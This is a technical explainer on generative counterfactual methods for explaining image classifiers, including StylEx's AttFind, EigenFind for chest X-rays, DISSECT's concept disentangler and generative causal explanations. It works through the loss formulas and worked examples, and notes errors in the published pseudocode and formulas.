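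In their account for general readers, Lang and Mosseri credit the classifier loss with making the retinal disease appear and do not mention the appended output. They may well be right. The best support comes from the chest X-ray sequel to progressive exaggeration, where removing the KL loss roughly halved the success rate even though the generator still received the bin number. However, that generator had to change an image's score, which is harder than preserving it. No equivalent test exists of StylEx with only the input or only the loss.

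The quality of StylEx's reconstructions is weak evidence that the classifier influenced training, as a replication showed by accident. van de Geijn and colleagues trained a small StylEx on handwritten eights and nines, then found that their classifier labelled every image an eight. Its output gave the generator no useful information and left no error for the classifier loss to correct, so, as they point out, they had in effect trained without a classifier, yet the model still learned to reconstruct the digits. They ran out of time to train matched models with and without a working classifier, which would have tested the StylEx paper's central claim.

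### Seven classifiers

*Explaining in Style* applied the method to seven tasks:

| Images | Dataset | What the classifier distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | AFHQ | Cats and dogs |
| Animal faces | AFHQ | Species of wild cat |
| Human faces | FFHQ | Perceived gender |
| Human faces | FFHQ | Perceived age |
| Leaves | PlantVillage | Healthy and sick leaves |
| Retinas | Retinal Fundus | Diabetic macular edema and its absence |
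| Birds | CUB-2011 | 200 species |

All seven classifiers use MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones. The paper reports accuracy of 95% or more on test images, which would be unusually high for 200 species of bird. In the two face tasks, "perceived" means that the labels record how old a person looks or which gender they appear to have. FFHQ's 70,000 photographs come with no official labels for age or gender, and van de Geijn and colleagues could not find out where Google's labels came from.

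The 2023 medical study extended the design to classifiers that make several predictions at once. A classifier of eye photographs might predict low haemoglobin (a sign of anaemia), sex and whether the patient is over 60. Lang and colleagues append all of these outputs to the latent code and sum their cross-entropy losses. They can then adjust one style coordinate and see which predictions change. Thicker eyeliner, for example, raised the predicted probabilities of low haemoglobin and of being female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the expert panel that reviewed the images suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a sign of sex.

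### Mistakes included

StylEx's loss doesn't use the true label. Suppose the classifier gives a photo of a dog 0.8 for "cat". The classifier output appended to the photo's code then mostly indicates a cat, and the classifier loss rises if the copy is easier to recognise as a dog. Training therefore preserves the error, and ideally also whatever in the photo caused it.

This follows from the purpose of *Explaining in Style*, which is to explain what a classifier has learned, including biases from its training data. In Lang and Mosseri's words, the method "explains a classifier, not reality". For example, glasses are one of the age classifier's top attributes, and adding them to a face makes the classifier more likely to call the person old. Wearing glasses doesn't make anyone older, so the attribute is evidence about the classifier and the photographs it learned from.

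For the medical and plant classifiers, the top attributes match known signs of disease. The *Explaining in Style* project page lists exudates and cotton-wool spots (pale, fluffy patches) for the retina, and the base colour and a rotten tip for the leaves. These matches suggest that the classifiers learned something sensible, but they are weaker evidence that StylEx tracks the classifier rather than the disease, because a method that learned how sick leaves differ from healthy ones would find the same attributes. The classifier's decision agrees with the true label on at least 95% of images. The images where they disagree would make a better test, but van de Geijn and colleagues note that the paper shows no examples of them.

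### The chest X-ray version

In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) rebuilt StylEx for chest X-rays from CheXpert, one of the collections that Singla and colleagues had used. They used a separate generator and DenseNet classifier for each of three conditions: cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). Each classifier separates X-rays showing its condition from healthy X-rays. The accompanying code, CAMP-eXplain-AI's *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), comes with a warning that the two classes should be balanced for the method to work properly. It lists FID scores of 9.9 to 12.1 for the three generators.

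StylEx appends the logits, but Atad and colleagues use only the predicted label, which they convert into an embedding, a learned list of numbers for each label. The generator therefore receives the classifier's decision but not its confidence. An X-ray that just crosses the threshold for cardiomegaly gets the same embedding as an extreme case, so the difference between them has to come through the encoder's code.

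They also give the label to the discriminator, whereas *Explaining in Style* describes conditioning only for the generator. A discriminator given the label can reject a realistic image of a healthy chest when the label is "cardiomegaly", which further pushes the generator to draw the disease. But as in progressive exaggeration, the discriminator can also reward changes that the classifier ignores.

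In one of Atad and colleagues' images, a healthy X-ray edited towards cardiomegaly acquired a pacemaker, which they take as a sign that the classifier associates pacemakers with heart disease. This is plausible, since the classifier only had to separate cardiomegaly patients from healthy people, and pacemakers would help it do so. But the discriminator would also favour a pacemaker, which could explain why one appeared even if the classifier doesn't rely on them. Erasing pacemakers from real X-rays and rerunning the classifier, as Singla and colleagues did with their own classifier, would help to decide between the two explanations.

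The source of the latent codes also differs. In every iteration, Atad and colleagues give the generator some codes that the encoder made from real X-rays and some made from random numbers, as in an ordinary StyleGAN. They expect the random codes to keep the generator's training stable. Random codes may also help with editing, because they train the generator on combinations of properties that no image in the collection has.

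Lang, of Google's team, told van de Geijn and colleagues that the team had tried two training schemes, one using only encoded photographs and one alternating them with random codes. A random code has no original photograph to reproduce, so only the adversarial loss applies to it. Van de Geijn and colleagues could not determine which scheme produced the published results, and in their own small replication experiments only the version without random codes converged. Atad and colleagues trained successfully with both kinds of code but did not train a version without random codes for comparison. They search the trained generators for cues with EigenFind, which changes many style coordinates together, whereas StylEx's AttFind changes one at a time.

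## How are the top-ranked coordinates chosen?

A StyleGAN2 generator for images of 256 by 256 pixels, the size StylEx uses, has 5,760 style coordinates that control feature maps, counting from the layer sizes in *StyleSpace Analysis*. A few may control cues the classifier relies on, but many control clothing, background or other things it ignores. *Explaining in Style* therefore includes a search procedure, AttFind, which runs after the generator is trained. It changes the coordinates one at a time and keeps the few with the largest effect on the classifier's output, before people look at the pictures.

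### What AttFind does in each round

AttFind looks for changes that push images towards one chosen class, *y*. If *y* is "dog", it starts from images that the classifier labels "cat". Finding the changes that push dog images towards "cat" takes a separate run. The user sets *M*, the number of coordinates to find, and *t*, the rise in the logit needed to count an image as explained.

1. For each image *x* and each coordinate *s* not yet on the list, the generator redraws the image twice, once with the coordinate moved up and once with it moved down.
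2. The classifier scores each redrawn image $\tilde{x}$, and AttFind records the change in the logit for *y*. With *d* for the direction, this is $\Delta[x,s,d] = C_y(\tilde{x}) - C_y(x)$.
3. AttFind averages these changes over all the images, which gives every coordinate one average for moving up and one for moving down.
4. If both averages are positive, AttFind sets both to zero, which in effect discards the coordinate.
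5. It adds the coordinate and direction with the largest remaining average to the list.
6. It removes every image whose own logit rose by more than *t* under that change.
7. It returns to the first step with the images that are left.

Each test starts from the unedited image, so the logit changes are the same in every round. A program can compute them once and redo only the averages. Computing the logit changes takes the most computation. With 5,760 coordinates and two directions, each image needs 11,520 redrawings, or nearly 2.9 million for a set of 250 images.

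The paper measures effects in logits, which it describes as often preferred to probabilities for explaining classifiers. But its classifiers have a separate logit for each class, and AttFind uses only the logit for *y*. Suppose *y* is "dog", and an edit raises the "dog" logit from 1 to 2 and the "cat" logit from 1 to 2.5. AttFind records a gain of 1, although the probability of "dog" has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

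The rule in step 4 can also discard a real cue. Two images may respond in opposite ways to the same coordinate. For example, moving it up may change the first image's logit by +2 and the second's by −1, while moving it down changes the first by −1 and the second by +2. Both averages are +0.5, so AttFind discards the coordinate even though it had a clear and strong effect on each image.

The published pseudocode also contains a mistake. According to the paper's text, AttFind stops when no images remain or when it has found *M* coordinates. The printed loop instead continues while the list is shorter than *M* *or* some images remain, so it would stop only after reaching both limits. If the images ran out first, it would try to average over an empty set. If no coordinate led to the removal of some images, it would continue past *M*. Replacing "or" with "and" makes the loop match the text.

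### A worked example with four images

Suppose AttFind is choosing among three coordinates, using four images and a threshold of 1.0. The table gives the change in each image's logit when each coordinate is shifted in its better direction.

| Coordinate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
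| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Ranking by the plain average would give the order A, B, C. AttFind also selects A first, but then removes images 1 and 2 because A raised their logits by more than 1.0. On the remaining images, 3 and 4, B averages only 0.3 and C averages 1.7. AttFind therefore selects C, which explains both images, and stops without selecting B, even if the user asked for three coordinates.

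Removing explained images is meant to keep redundant cues off the list. But AttFind compares only logit changes, not the pictures, so it favours cues that cover different images, whether or not those cues look different. If A and B both widened the pupils, listing both would add little. But if B opened the mouth instead, AttFind would leave out a second cue because images 1 and 2 already had an explanation. AttFind could also list the same cue twice. For example, A and C might both add glasses, with one working on brightly lit faces and the other on dark ones.

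This way of choosing coordinates could hide a shortcut. Suppose the classifier labels a set of X-rays as cardiomegaly, and *y* is "healthy". Coordinate A shrinks the heart, and coordinate B erases a pacemaker. If both push the classifier toward *y* for the same patients and A has the larger effect, AttFind will list A but may leave out B. Someone checking the classifier would then see only the sensible cue, heart size. Printing each coordinate's plain average effect next to AttFind's list would reveal B, and would take almost no extra computation because the search has already measured every change.

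Still, AttFind does not select cues based on whether they are sensible. In their later medical work on eight prediction tasks, Lang and colleagues found that the automatically learned attributes included both recognised signs of disease and confounders such as underexposed chest X-rays.

Van de Geijn and colleagues ran AttFind on 250 latent codes and recovered the original top attributes for the age classifier. The top four were skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and dark or white hair. The effect sizes were less certain. One image had a probability of 17% in the original paper but 39% with both Google's published classifier and the rebuilt one. The test also reused the original generator, so it doesn't show whether a newly trained generator would give the same list.

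### How large a step, and how large an effect

AttFind's results depend on how far it moves each coordinate, and the pseudocode doesn't give a distance. Van de Geijn and colleagues describe the step as a fixed amount. The code that accompanies the chest X-ray version of StylEx, CAMP-eXplain-AI's *Style CheXplain* (2022), uses a different rule. It finds the lowest and highest values that the coordinate takes in a sample of images, then moves the coordinate towards one of these extremes and well past it:

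$$\text{upward shift} = 2.5 \times (s_{max} - s)$$

If a coordinate ranges from −1 to 3 and has the value 1 in an image, the upward shift is 5 and the new value is 6, twice the highest value in the sample. If the coordinate is already at 3, the image does not change.

Scaling the step this way helps for two reasons. Some coordinates vary much more than others, so a fixed step could be huge for one and negligible for another, and a face that already has glasses can't show what adding glasses would do. But the measured effect then comes partly from values that the generator never used for any image in the sample, and pictures made with those values may not look natural. A single unusual image can also change the result for all the others. If one outlier raised the maximum in the example from 3 to 5, the upward shift would double from 5 to 10.

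Changing the step size can reorder the list, because some effects level off and others keep growing. Once a face has glasses, pushing that coordinate further may add little, while skin can go on getting darker. The glasses coordinate would then rank higher with a small step, and the skin coordinate with a large one. Users can check for this by repeating the search with a few step sizes and seeing which coordinates stay near the top.

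The threshold matters as much as the step. A high threshold turns AttFind into plain averaging. If *t* is raised to 3.5 in the four-image example, no coordinate explains any image, so AttFind removes nothing and ranks the coordinates A, B, C. A low threshold can end the search before it reaches a strong cue. If *t* is lowered to 0.15, A explains all four images, including two whose logits rose by only 0.2, so AttFind stops after A and never finds C.

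CAMP-eXplain-AI's code also contains a ranking function that it marks as coming from the StylEx paper. This function differs from the pseudocode in several ways:

- It stops only when it has a fixed number of coordinates.
- It adds up the effects of all the coordinates selected so far and drops an image once the total reaches 0.2. In the pseudocode, one coordinate has to explain the image by itself.
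- It counts negative effects as zero before averaging. A coordinate that raises half the logits by 2 and lowers the other half by 2 averages 0 in the pseudocode and 1 in the code.
- It has no rule against coordinates that raise the score in both directions.

A separate function filters out images that respond strongly to too many coordinates, by default those with more than 750 recorded effects above 0.3. These images may be close to the classifier's decision boundary, where almost any change affects its output.

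The function's documentation describes the 0.2 limit as a change in probability, but the script that measures the effects stores differences between raw classifier outputs (logits). Starting from a probability of 0.5, a logit change of 0.2 raises the probability only to 0.55, and reaching 0.7 takes a logit change of 0.85. Applying the default limit to logits will therefore drop images much too early.

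### Choosing attributes for one image

A list based on averages may not suit a particular photograph. A coordinate that adds grey hair could have a large average effect but no effect on a photograph of a bald man. *Explaining in Style* offers two ways to choose attributes for a single image, both starting from those AttFind has already found.

**Independent selection** changes each attribute separately, measures the effect on the classifier's output for a given image, and returns the *k* attributes with the largest effects. The user sees *k* edited pictures, each with one change. In the paper's example, five attributes each had a considerable effect on the age classifier's output for one face, and they differed from the attributes with the largest average effects.

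Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt this procedure and also got a different list for a single face: glasses, white hair, neck coverage, a receding hairline and shiny white hair. Two of the five concern white hair. Independent selection doesn't remove images as AttFind does, so it can't leave out an attribute that repeats an earlier one. In the four-image example with the threshold of 3.5, AttFind would list A, B and C. Independent selection would then rank A and B highest for image 1, even if they made the same visible change.

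**Subset selection** looks for a set of attributes that together flip the decision. It changes the most influential attribute, then tests the remaining ones on the edited image and adds the one that now helps most. It repeats this step until the predicted class flips. The search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best change at each step and never undoes an earlier one. With ten attributes there are 1,024 possible subsets, but the greedy search needs at most 55 tests.

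Suppose AttFind's list includes both A and B, and image 1's logit must rise by 3.2 before the class flips. Changing A raises it by 3.0. Changing B in the original image would have raised it by 2.4, but if B makes nearly the same change as A, it might now add only 0.1. Another attribute that adds 0.3 would then be the better choice. Subset selection measures each effect again after every change, so it partly avoids the repetition that affects Independent selection.

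The paper demonstrates Subset selection on an image of a diseased leaf. Changing any one of three attributes changed the probability of "healthy" only slightly, but changing all three together flipped the classifier's decision. Independent selection would have shown three images that the classifier still labeled sick.

### Ranking by labels

Before StylEx, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman used a simpler method in *StyleSpace Analysis* to find coordinates for a known attribute. They started from example images with the attribute, such as images of people with grey hair, and looked for coordinates whose values were unusual in those images.

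For every example, the method subtracts the coordinate's average over all generated images and divides by its standard deviation. It then takes the mean $\mu^e_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma^e_u$ of these scaled differences over the examples and ranks each coordinate *u* by their ratio:

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu^e_u|}{\sigma^e_u}$$

The ratio is higher for coordinates that deviate consistently across the examples. A coordinate that lies 1.5 standard deviations above average in the examples, with a spread of 0.5, scores 3, while one that lies 2 above average with a spread of 2 scores 1. AttFind's average doesn't take consistency into account, so a coordinate that adds 10 to one logit and nothing to nine others ranks the same as one that adds 1 to all ten.

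To test the ranking, Wu and colleagues used 1,000 examples for each attribute and inspected the top 30 coordinates by eye. For 14 of the 16 attributes that had a coordinate of their own, the top-ranked coordinate was a correct one. With only 20 examples, a correct coordinate for sideburns, smiling and grey hair ranked in the top five more than 92% of the time when the search covered only coordinates that act on the right part of the face.

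This takes much less computation than AttFind because it doesn't redraw any images during the ranking. A cue with no name has no labelled examples, so images that the classifier labels "old" could be used instead. The ranking would then show which coordinates tend to be unusual in those images, but this is only a correlation. If older people in the collection mostly posed in front of dark backgrounds, the background coordinate would rank highly even if the classifier ignored backgrounds. AttFind would darken the background and find that the classifier's output didn't change.

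*Explaining in Style* used label-based ranking as a baseline for AttFind. When both methods chose coordinates from generators trained without the classifier, AttFind's choices flipped far more of the classifier's decisions on faces. This supports directly measuring how changing a coordinate affects the classifier's output, although Wu and colleagues designed label-based ranking for editing pictures, not for explaining classifiers.

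### Ranking a handful of concepts

In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) avoid most of the search by training a generator with only a few controls, which they call concepts. The user chooses how many, and their experiments used two or five. A user can look at all of them, but in the appendix they suggest ranking the concepts by "importance" so that users can concentrate on the ones that matter most.

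One measure of importance is the correlation between the probability requested from the generator and the probability the classifier gives to the resulting image. In an experiment with synthetic skin lesions, the five concepts scored between 0.90 and 0.94. A concept that combined surgical markings with colour scored 0.92, higher than lesion diameter, although surgical markings are not a sign of melanoma. On celebrity faces, blond hair scored 0.845 and a fringe 0.842. Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected the scores to be similar because they had designed the experiments symmetrically.

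DISSECT trains every concept to reach whatever probability the user requests, so a high correlation shows that the control works but doesn't show how much the classifier relies on that concept in ordinary photographs. A weak cue could score as highly as a strong one if the generator exaggerated it enough. AttFind comes closer to capturing a cue's strength because it changes the coordinate by a fixed amount and measures how far the output moves, though the choice of step size is a problem. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the benefit of ranking as a hypothesis that future user studies would need to test.

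### EigenFind: fewer directions, each changing more

Atad and colleagues report that AttFind, which tries every coordinate, took 12 hours on their chest X-rays using one graphics processor. Their alternative, EigenFind, took five minutes because it tests a few directions that each move many style coordinates together.

The directions come from the generator's affine maps. If *A* is the matrix that contains the weights of all these maps, moving the latent code *w* by a vector *v* changes the style coordinates by *Av*. EigenFind looks for vectors of length 1 that change the style coordinates most, which means making this quantity as large as possible:

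$$\lVert Av \rVert^2 = v^T A^T A\, v$$

The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of $A^T A$. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. The encoder computes the latent code of each X-ray, and the generator redraws the X-ray with the code moved by 10 units along each direction, both forwards and backwards.
2. EigenFind averages the change in the classifier's output over all the X-rays and ranks the directions.
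3. Starting with the top direction, it checks which X-rays change class, removes them and tries the next direction on the rest.

Unlike AttFind, EigenFind doesn't recalculate the averages after removing images. If A, B and C in the earlier example were directions, it would try them in that order. It removes images only to keep track of which ones still need a counterfactual.

Atad and colleagues compared the two searches on 600 random images for each condition. They counted an image as explained if the search produced a version that the classifier assigned to the other class.

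| Search | Time taken | Explained, cardiomegaly | Explained, pleural effusion | Explained, atelectasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFind | 12 hours | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| EigenFind | 5 minutes | 95% | 91% | 94% |

According to the paper, EigenFind considers the top eight eigenvectors, but the paper's table of radiologists' findings lists directions such as v17, v18 and v15. By default, CAMP-eXplain-AI's code tests 20 eigenvectors, numbered 0 to 19, and keeps the eight combinations of eigenvector and sign that affect the classifier most. The "eight" in the paper is therefore probably the number kept, and the pseudocode wrongly implies that the search tests only the first eight.

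The figure for AttFind's search also looks wrong. Atad and colleagues count 3,040 coordinates in a generator for 256-pixel images, excluding those that control the conversion into colours. But *StyleSpace Analysis* gives 3,040 as the number that control that conversion in a generator for 1,024-pixel images. The correct number is probably close to 5,760. The correction wouldn't affect the measured times, and it would make EigenFind's reduction in the number of tests even greater.

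The similar flip rates are less informative than they look, because EigenFind changes many style coordinates at once and nobody matched the size of its steps to AttFind's. A large enough change in almost any direction might flip a decision. The released code may also give EigenFind an advantage, because it compares the score of the real X-ray with the score of a redrawn and altered one. If redrawing alone flips the class, the flip can be attributed to a direction that had no effect. The code for AttFind avoids this error by comparing two generated images.

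EigenFind also separates cues less well than StyleSpace. Radiologists looked at ten healthy X-rays after a move along each of the three most significant directions, and every direction brought out at least two of the features on their list for the disease. This helps show that the generator can draw the disease, but it doesn't reveal which of the features changed the classifier's output. Progressive exaggeration has the same problem because it has only one control.

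EigenFind may never test a subtle cue, because it first selects 20 directions based only on how much they change the style coordinates, without using the classifier. A small deposit on a retina, for example, might need only a slight change in a few coordinates, so its direction could rank far down the list. But EigenFind has an advantage when no single coordinate controls a property, as Wu and colleagues found for "young". A direction that moves many coordinates together might capture such a property, where AttFind would find only parts of it.

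A sensible compromise would be to use EigenFind for a quick look and AttFind for the list of cues, since AttFind needs to run only once per class. If the twelve hours for 600 images covers one condition, each image takes 72 seconds. Van de Geijn and colleagues needed about a minute per image, even with 32-by-32-pixel images.

### Cues that work only in combination

AttFind can miss a cue whose effect depends on another cue. In one experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, a picture of a coloured object in a room counts as "coloured correctly" if the object is red *or* the floor is cyan. If neither is true, changing either colour appropriately changes the label to "correct", so a search that makes one change at a time can find both cues.

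Flipping the label the other way is harder when the object is red and the floor is cyan, because either colour alone is enough to keep the label "correct". A classifier that followed the rule exactly would hardly respond to a change in just one colour, so both coordinates would look useless on such pictures. DISSECT flipped the label because each of its concepts can alter several things at once, and on these pictures both of its concepts changed the object and the floor together.

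A real classifier's logit might fall a little after the first change even though its decision stayed the same. Because AttFind measures logits, it might then detect both coordinates, but it would underestimate their effects.

Testing every pair of coordinates would be too slow. With 5,760 coordinates there are about 16.6 million pairs, and each pair has four combinations of up and down, so testing one image would require more than 66 million redrawings. If testing the coordinates one at a time takes a minute, testing the pairs would take about four days.

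Subset selection measures some combinations, since it tests each new attribute on an image that already contains the earlier changes. But it chooses only from AttFind's list, which won't include two coordinates that do nothing separately, however strong their combined effect. Even if both were on the list, a greedy search would gain nothing by adding the first, because it helps only once the second is added.

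## Can a generator be trained to keep the cues apart from the start?

AttFind and EigenFind both search an already trained generator, whose training did not require each control to stand for one cue. Other designs, such as DISSECT, generative causal explanations and DISCOVER, include this requirement in the training. These three give the generator a small number of controls and a loss that rewards keeping them separate. All three keep the classifier frozen, and none needs labeled cues.

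### DISSECT's matrix of levels and concepts

In progressive exaggeration, the generator receives a latent code and a bin number. DISSECT keeps that arrangement and adds a choice of concept. Each request now specifies the probability *p* that the classifier should give the new picture and the concept *k* that the generator should use to reach that probability.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues encode the request as a matrix with a row for each probability level and a column for each of the *K* concepts. Every entry is 0 except for a single 1. With four levels (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and two concepts, a request for a probability of 0.7 through the second concept looks like this:

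$$c(0.7,\,2) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 is in the third row because 0.7 lies between 2/3 and 1. The generator then combines the matrix with the photograph's latent code to draw the new picture, $\bar{x}_{p,k} = G(E(x), c(p,k))$. A simpler code would put *p* itself in the column for the chosen concept, but GANs usually handle continuous inputs of this kind less well than a fixed set of levels.

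Moving the 1 down a column produces a concept traversal, a series of pictures in which one concept grows. All the columns share a starting point. If the requested level matches the classifier's output on the original photograph, every concept should return that photograph unchanged. DISSECT enforces this by averaging progressive exaggeration's reconstruction and cycle losses over the concepts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\lVert x - G(x, c(f(x),k))\rVert_1 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_p\lVert x - G(\bar{x}_{p,k}, c(f(x),k))\rVert_1$$

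(The encoder is part of *G* in these formulas.) DISSECT also keeps the adversarial loss and the loss that compares the classifier's output with the requested probability. The paper prints the latter as:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = p\log f(\bar{x}_{p,k}) + (1-p)\log\big(1 - f(\bar{x}_{p,k})\big)$$

This formula lacks a minus sign. If the requested probability is 0.8, the printed expression equals −0.50 when the classifier returns 0.8 and −1.33 when it returns 0.2. Minimising it would therefore train the generator towards the wrong output, and the value would keep falling as the classifier's output approached 0. With a minus sign in front, the two losses become 0.50 and 1.33, so the correct output has the lower loss. The omission is almost certainly a printing error, since a footnote in the paper describes the term as a log loss to be minimised and the trained generators do follow the requested probabilities.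 The corrected loss gives the generator the same gradients as progressive exaggeration's KL loss.

### The network that guesses which concept changed

The extra columns alone don't separate the cues. EPE-mod, the variant of progressive exaggeration with several paths, has the columns but no loss that compares them. In the experiment with red objects and cyan floors, it learned the same colour change on both paths. Changing either colour was enough to satisfy the classifier loss, so training didn't require the generator to learn both.

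DISSECT therefore trains another network, the concept disentangler *R*, alongside the generator. It looks at a picture before and after a change and estimates which of the *K* concepts produced the change. One round of training works as follows:

1. The generator changes a photograph *x* through a randomly chosen concept *k*, giving $\bar{x}_k$.
2. The disentangler receives the pair $(x, \bar{x}_k)$ and gives each concept a probability.
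3. The generator uses the same concept to return the changed picture to its original level, giving $\tilde{x}_k$.
4. The disentangler receives the pair $(\bar{x}_k, \tilde{x}_k)$ and guesses again.
5. The loss rises if either guess gives the true concept a low probability, and its gradient adjusts both the disentangler and the generator.

Writing $R_k$ for the probability given to the true concept, the loss is the cross-entropy:

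$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\log R_k(x, \bar{x}_k) - \log R_k(\bar{x}_k, \tilde{x}_k)$$

If two concepts make identical changes, even a perfect disentangler can only guess, giving each a probability of 0.5. The loss is then 0.69 for each pair of pictures, or 1.39 in total. Only the generator can reduce this loss, by making one concept change the floor and the other the object. Once the disentangler gives the right concept a probability of 0.95, the total loss falls to 0.10. The disentangler and the generator are thus trained to reduce the same loss, whereas a discriminator is trained against the generator.

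The paper isn't entirely clear about the disentangler's output. It describes *R* as a classifier with *K* classes, which normally means that the probabilities add up to 1. But it also has *R* return probabilities near 0 for every concept when a picture has only been rebuilt, which requires a separate yes-or-no output for each concept. The printed loss includes only the true concept, so a disentangler with separate outputs could reach zero loss by answering "yes" to every concept, without separating anything. To prevent this, the loss would also need to penalise wrong "yes" answers.

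A low loss also doesn't mean that each concept is a different cue, because the disentangler only has to tell the changes apart. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave DISSECT a picture with a red object and a floor that wasn't cyan, one concept turned the object orange and the other turned it violet. Both removed the same cue, the red object, but orange and violet are easy to distinguish. In their experiment with synthetic skin lesions, one of the five concepts changed the colour, and another changed both the surgical markings and the colour. The disentangler could have recognised the second concept from the markings alone, so the loss would have done little to remove the colour change from it.

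The weight of the disentangler's loss needs care. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 on celebrity faces. Larger weights made the concepts easier to tell apart up to a point, but a weight of 10 ruined the generator:

| Weight of the disentangler's loss | Correlation between requested and actual probability | Accuracy of a classifier trained to spot generated faces |
|---|---|---|
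| 0.1 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 99.7% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. At a weight of 10, the faces were obviously fake and no longer matched the request. The team used a weight of 2 for the faces and skin lesions, but 10 for the coloured objects. They picked these weights partly by looking at generated pictures after 30,000 training batches, so a new user would probably have to repeat the tuning for each collection of images.

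DISSECT is less sensitive to mediocre pictures than to a bad weight. In another test, a smaller generator produced images that a classifier could identify as fake 99% of the time, but the correlation between requested and actual probability was still 0.82. An even smaller generator failed completely. So did one trained only to make realistic pictures, whose correlation was zero.

### Splitting the latent code in two

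Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tried to get separate concepts from variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder gives each latent number a mean and a spread, its decoder draws an image from a random sample, and a penalty keeps the latent numbers close to independent normal distributions. The team took four VAEs designed to separate properties and added a training term to make the first *K* latent numbers affect the classifier's output. They tried many versions of this term with little success. The classifier's output rarely rose steadily along one latent number, and the latent numbers meant to be neutral came to affect it about as much as the others.

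A year earlier, *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) had achieved a similar division on simpler images. Its VAE draws each image from two groups of latent numbers: α, which should affect the classifier's output, and β, which should not. For a classifier that separates handwritten threes from eights, α might control whether the loops are closed, and β might control the slant and thickness of the strokes.

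The generator *g* is trained to maximise a sum of two terms:

$$I(\alpha;Y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big)$$

The second term measures how closely the generated images match the real ones, and λ sets its weight. The first is the mutual information between α and the classifier's output *Y*, which measures how much knowing α reduces the uncertainty about the output:

$$I(\alpha;Y) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[H(Y\mid\alpha)\big]$$

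*H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one class is certain. If the classifier labels half of all generated digits "three" and half "eight", *H*(*Y*) is 0.69. If fixing α makes one label 90% likely, whatever the value of β, the remaining entropy is 0.33, so α carries 0.37 units of information about the output. If fixing α left the labels evenly split, α would carry none.

Averaging over β penalises any effect it has on the classifier, although the formula has no explicit term for this. Suppose that, with α fixed, half of the values of β give "three" a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.35. The average is 0.65, and the information in α drops to 0.05. The generator can raise it again by moving β's effect on the classifier into α.

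### What independence adds

Mutual information normally measures association, which isn't enough to show that a property affects the classifier. In photographs of cats and dogs, pointed ears often come with slit pupils, so knowing the shape of the ears would help predict the output of a classifier that used only the pupils. To test whether the ears matter, an experimenter would set their shape and leave the pupils alone. In causal models, this is called an intervention and written *do*(α).

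O'Shaughnessy and colleagues get round this problem by making the latent numbers independent of each other. If α and β are independent, learning the value of α reveals nothing about β. The values of β are then spread in the same way whether somebody observes a particular α or sets it, which gives:

$$p(Y\mid do(\alpha)) = p(Y\mid\alpha)$$

The mutual information therefore equals the "information flow" from α to *Y*, a causal measure defined through interventions. This means the generator can train on an ordinary mutual-information estimate and still optimise a causal quantity. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues stress that this depends on their model being right, because mutual information in general measures only correlation.

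The latent numbers affect the generated picture, which in turn affects the classifier's output. This causal chain concerns how the classifier responds to the generator's pictures, not what causes an animal to have pointed ears. The random codes used to estimate the mutual information are independent by construction. The match between generated and real images is less certain. If two properties nearly always occur together in photographs, sampling them independently may produce pictures unlike any in the collection, and the classifier's response to those pictures is less informative.

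The method is also much better at separating factors that affect the classifier's output from those that don't than at separating one cue from another. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show this with a simple classifier that answers "yes" only if two conditions hold, one on each axis of a plane. With two numbers in α, the mutual-information term is highest when both point in the same diagonal direction, halfway between the axes, because moving that way changes the output most. Only the data-matching term pushes them apart, so if λ is too small, both numbers control the same mix of the two cues.

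For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted evidence, they prove that a single α lines up exactly with the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest, assuming the data is spread evenly in all directions. This is reassuring because the method finds exactly what the classifier responds to. But if the classifier adds up evidence from the ears, eyes and mouth, that one direction changes all three together, much like the single control in progressive exaggeration.

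This affects how many controls the method finds. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest choosing the numbers in three steps:

1. With no α, add numbers to β until the generated images stop improving.
2. Convert one number from β to α, then raise λ until the images are about as good as before.
3. Repeat the second step until the mutual information stops rising, and use the settings from just before that point.

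In the linear case, a second α would add no information, so the procedure would stop at one, however many visible properties the classifier used. The experiments fit this pattern. The procedure chose one α for threes and eights and two for t-shirts, dresses and coats. Another experiment, with the digits 1, 4 and 9, also used two. Each time, the number of αs was one fewer than the number of classes, which is also how many numbers are needed to specify the class probabilities. So *K* seems to reflect the number of classes at least as much as the number of cues.

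Within those limits, the tests on small greyscale images went well. For threes and eights, changing α changed the digit and the classifier's decision, while changing any of the seven numbers in β changed only the style. For the clothes, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues replaced one latent number at a time with a random value and measured the classifier's accuracy. It fell considerably when they replaced either number in α, but hardly changed when they replaced one in β.

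### The replication

Four students at the University of Amsterdam repeated the work for a course. Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, rebuilt the models largely from the paper's description, because the published code did not run when they started. They reproduced the split between α and β on all three image sets, and got similar results when they extended the scrambling test to the digits.

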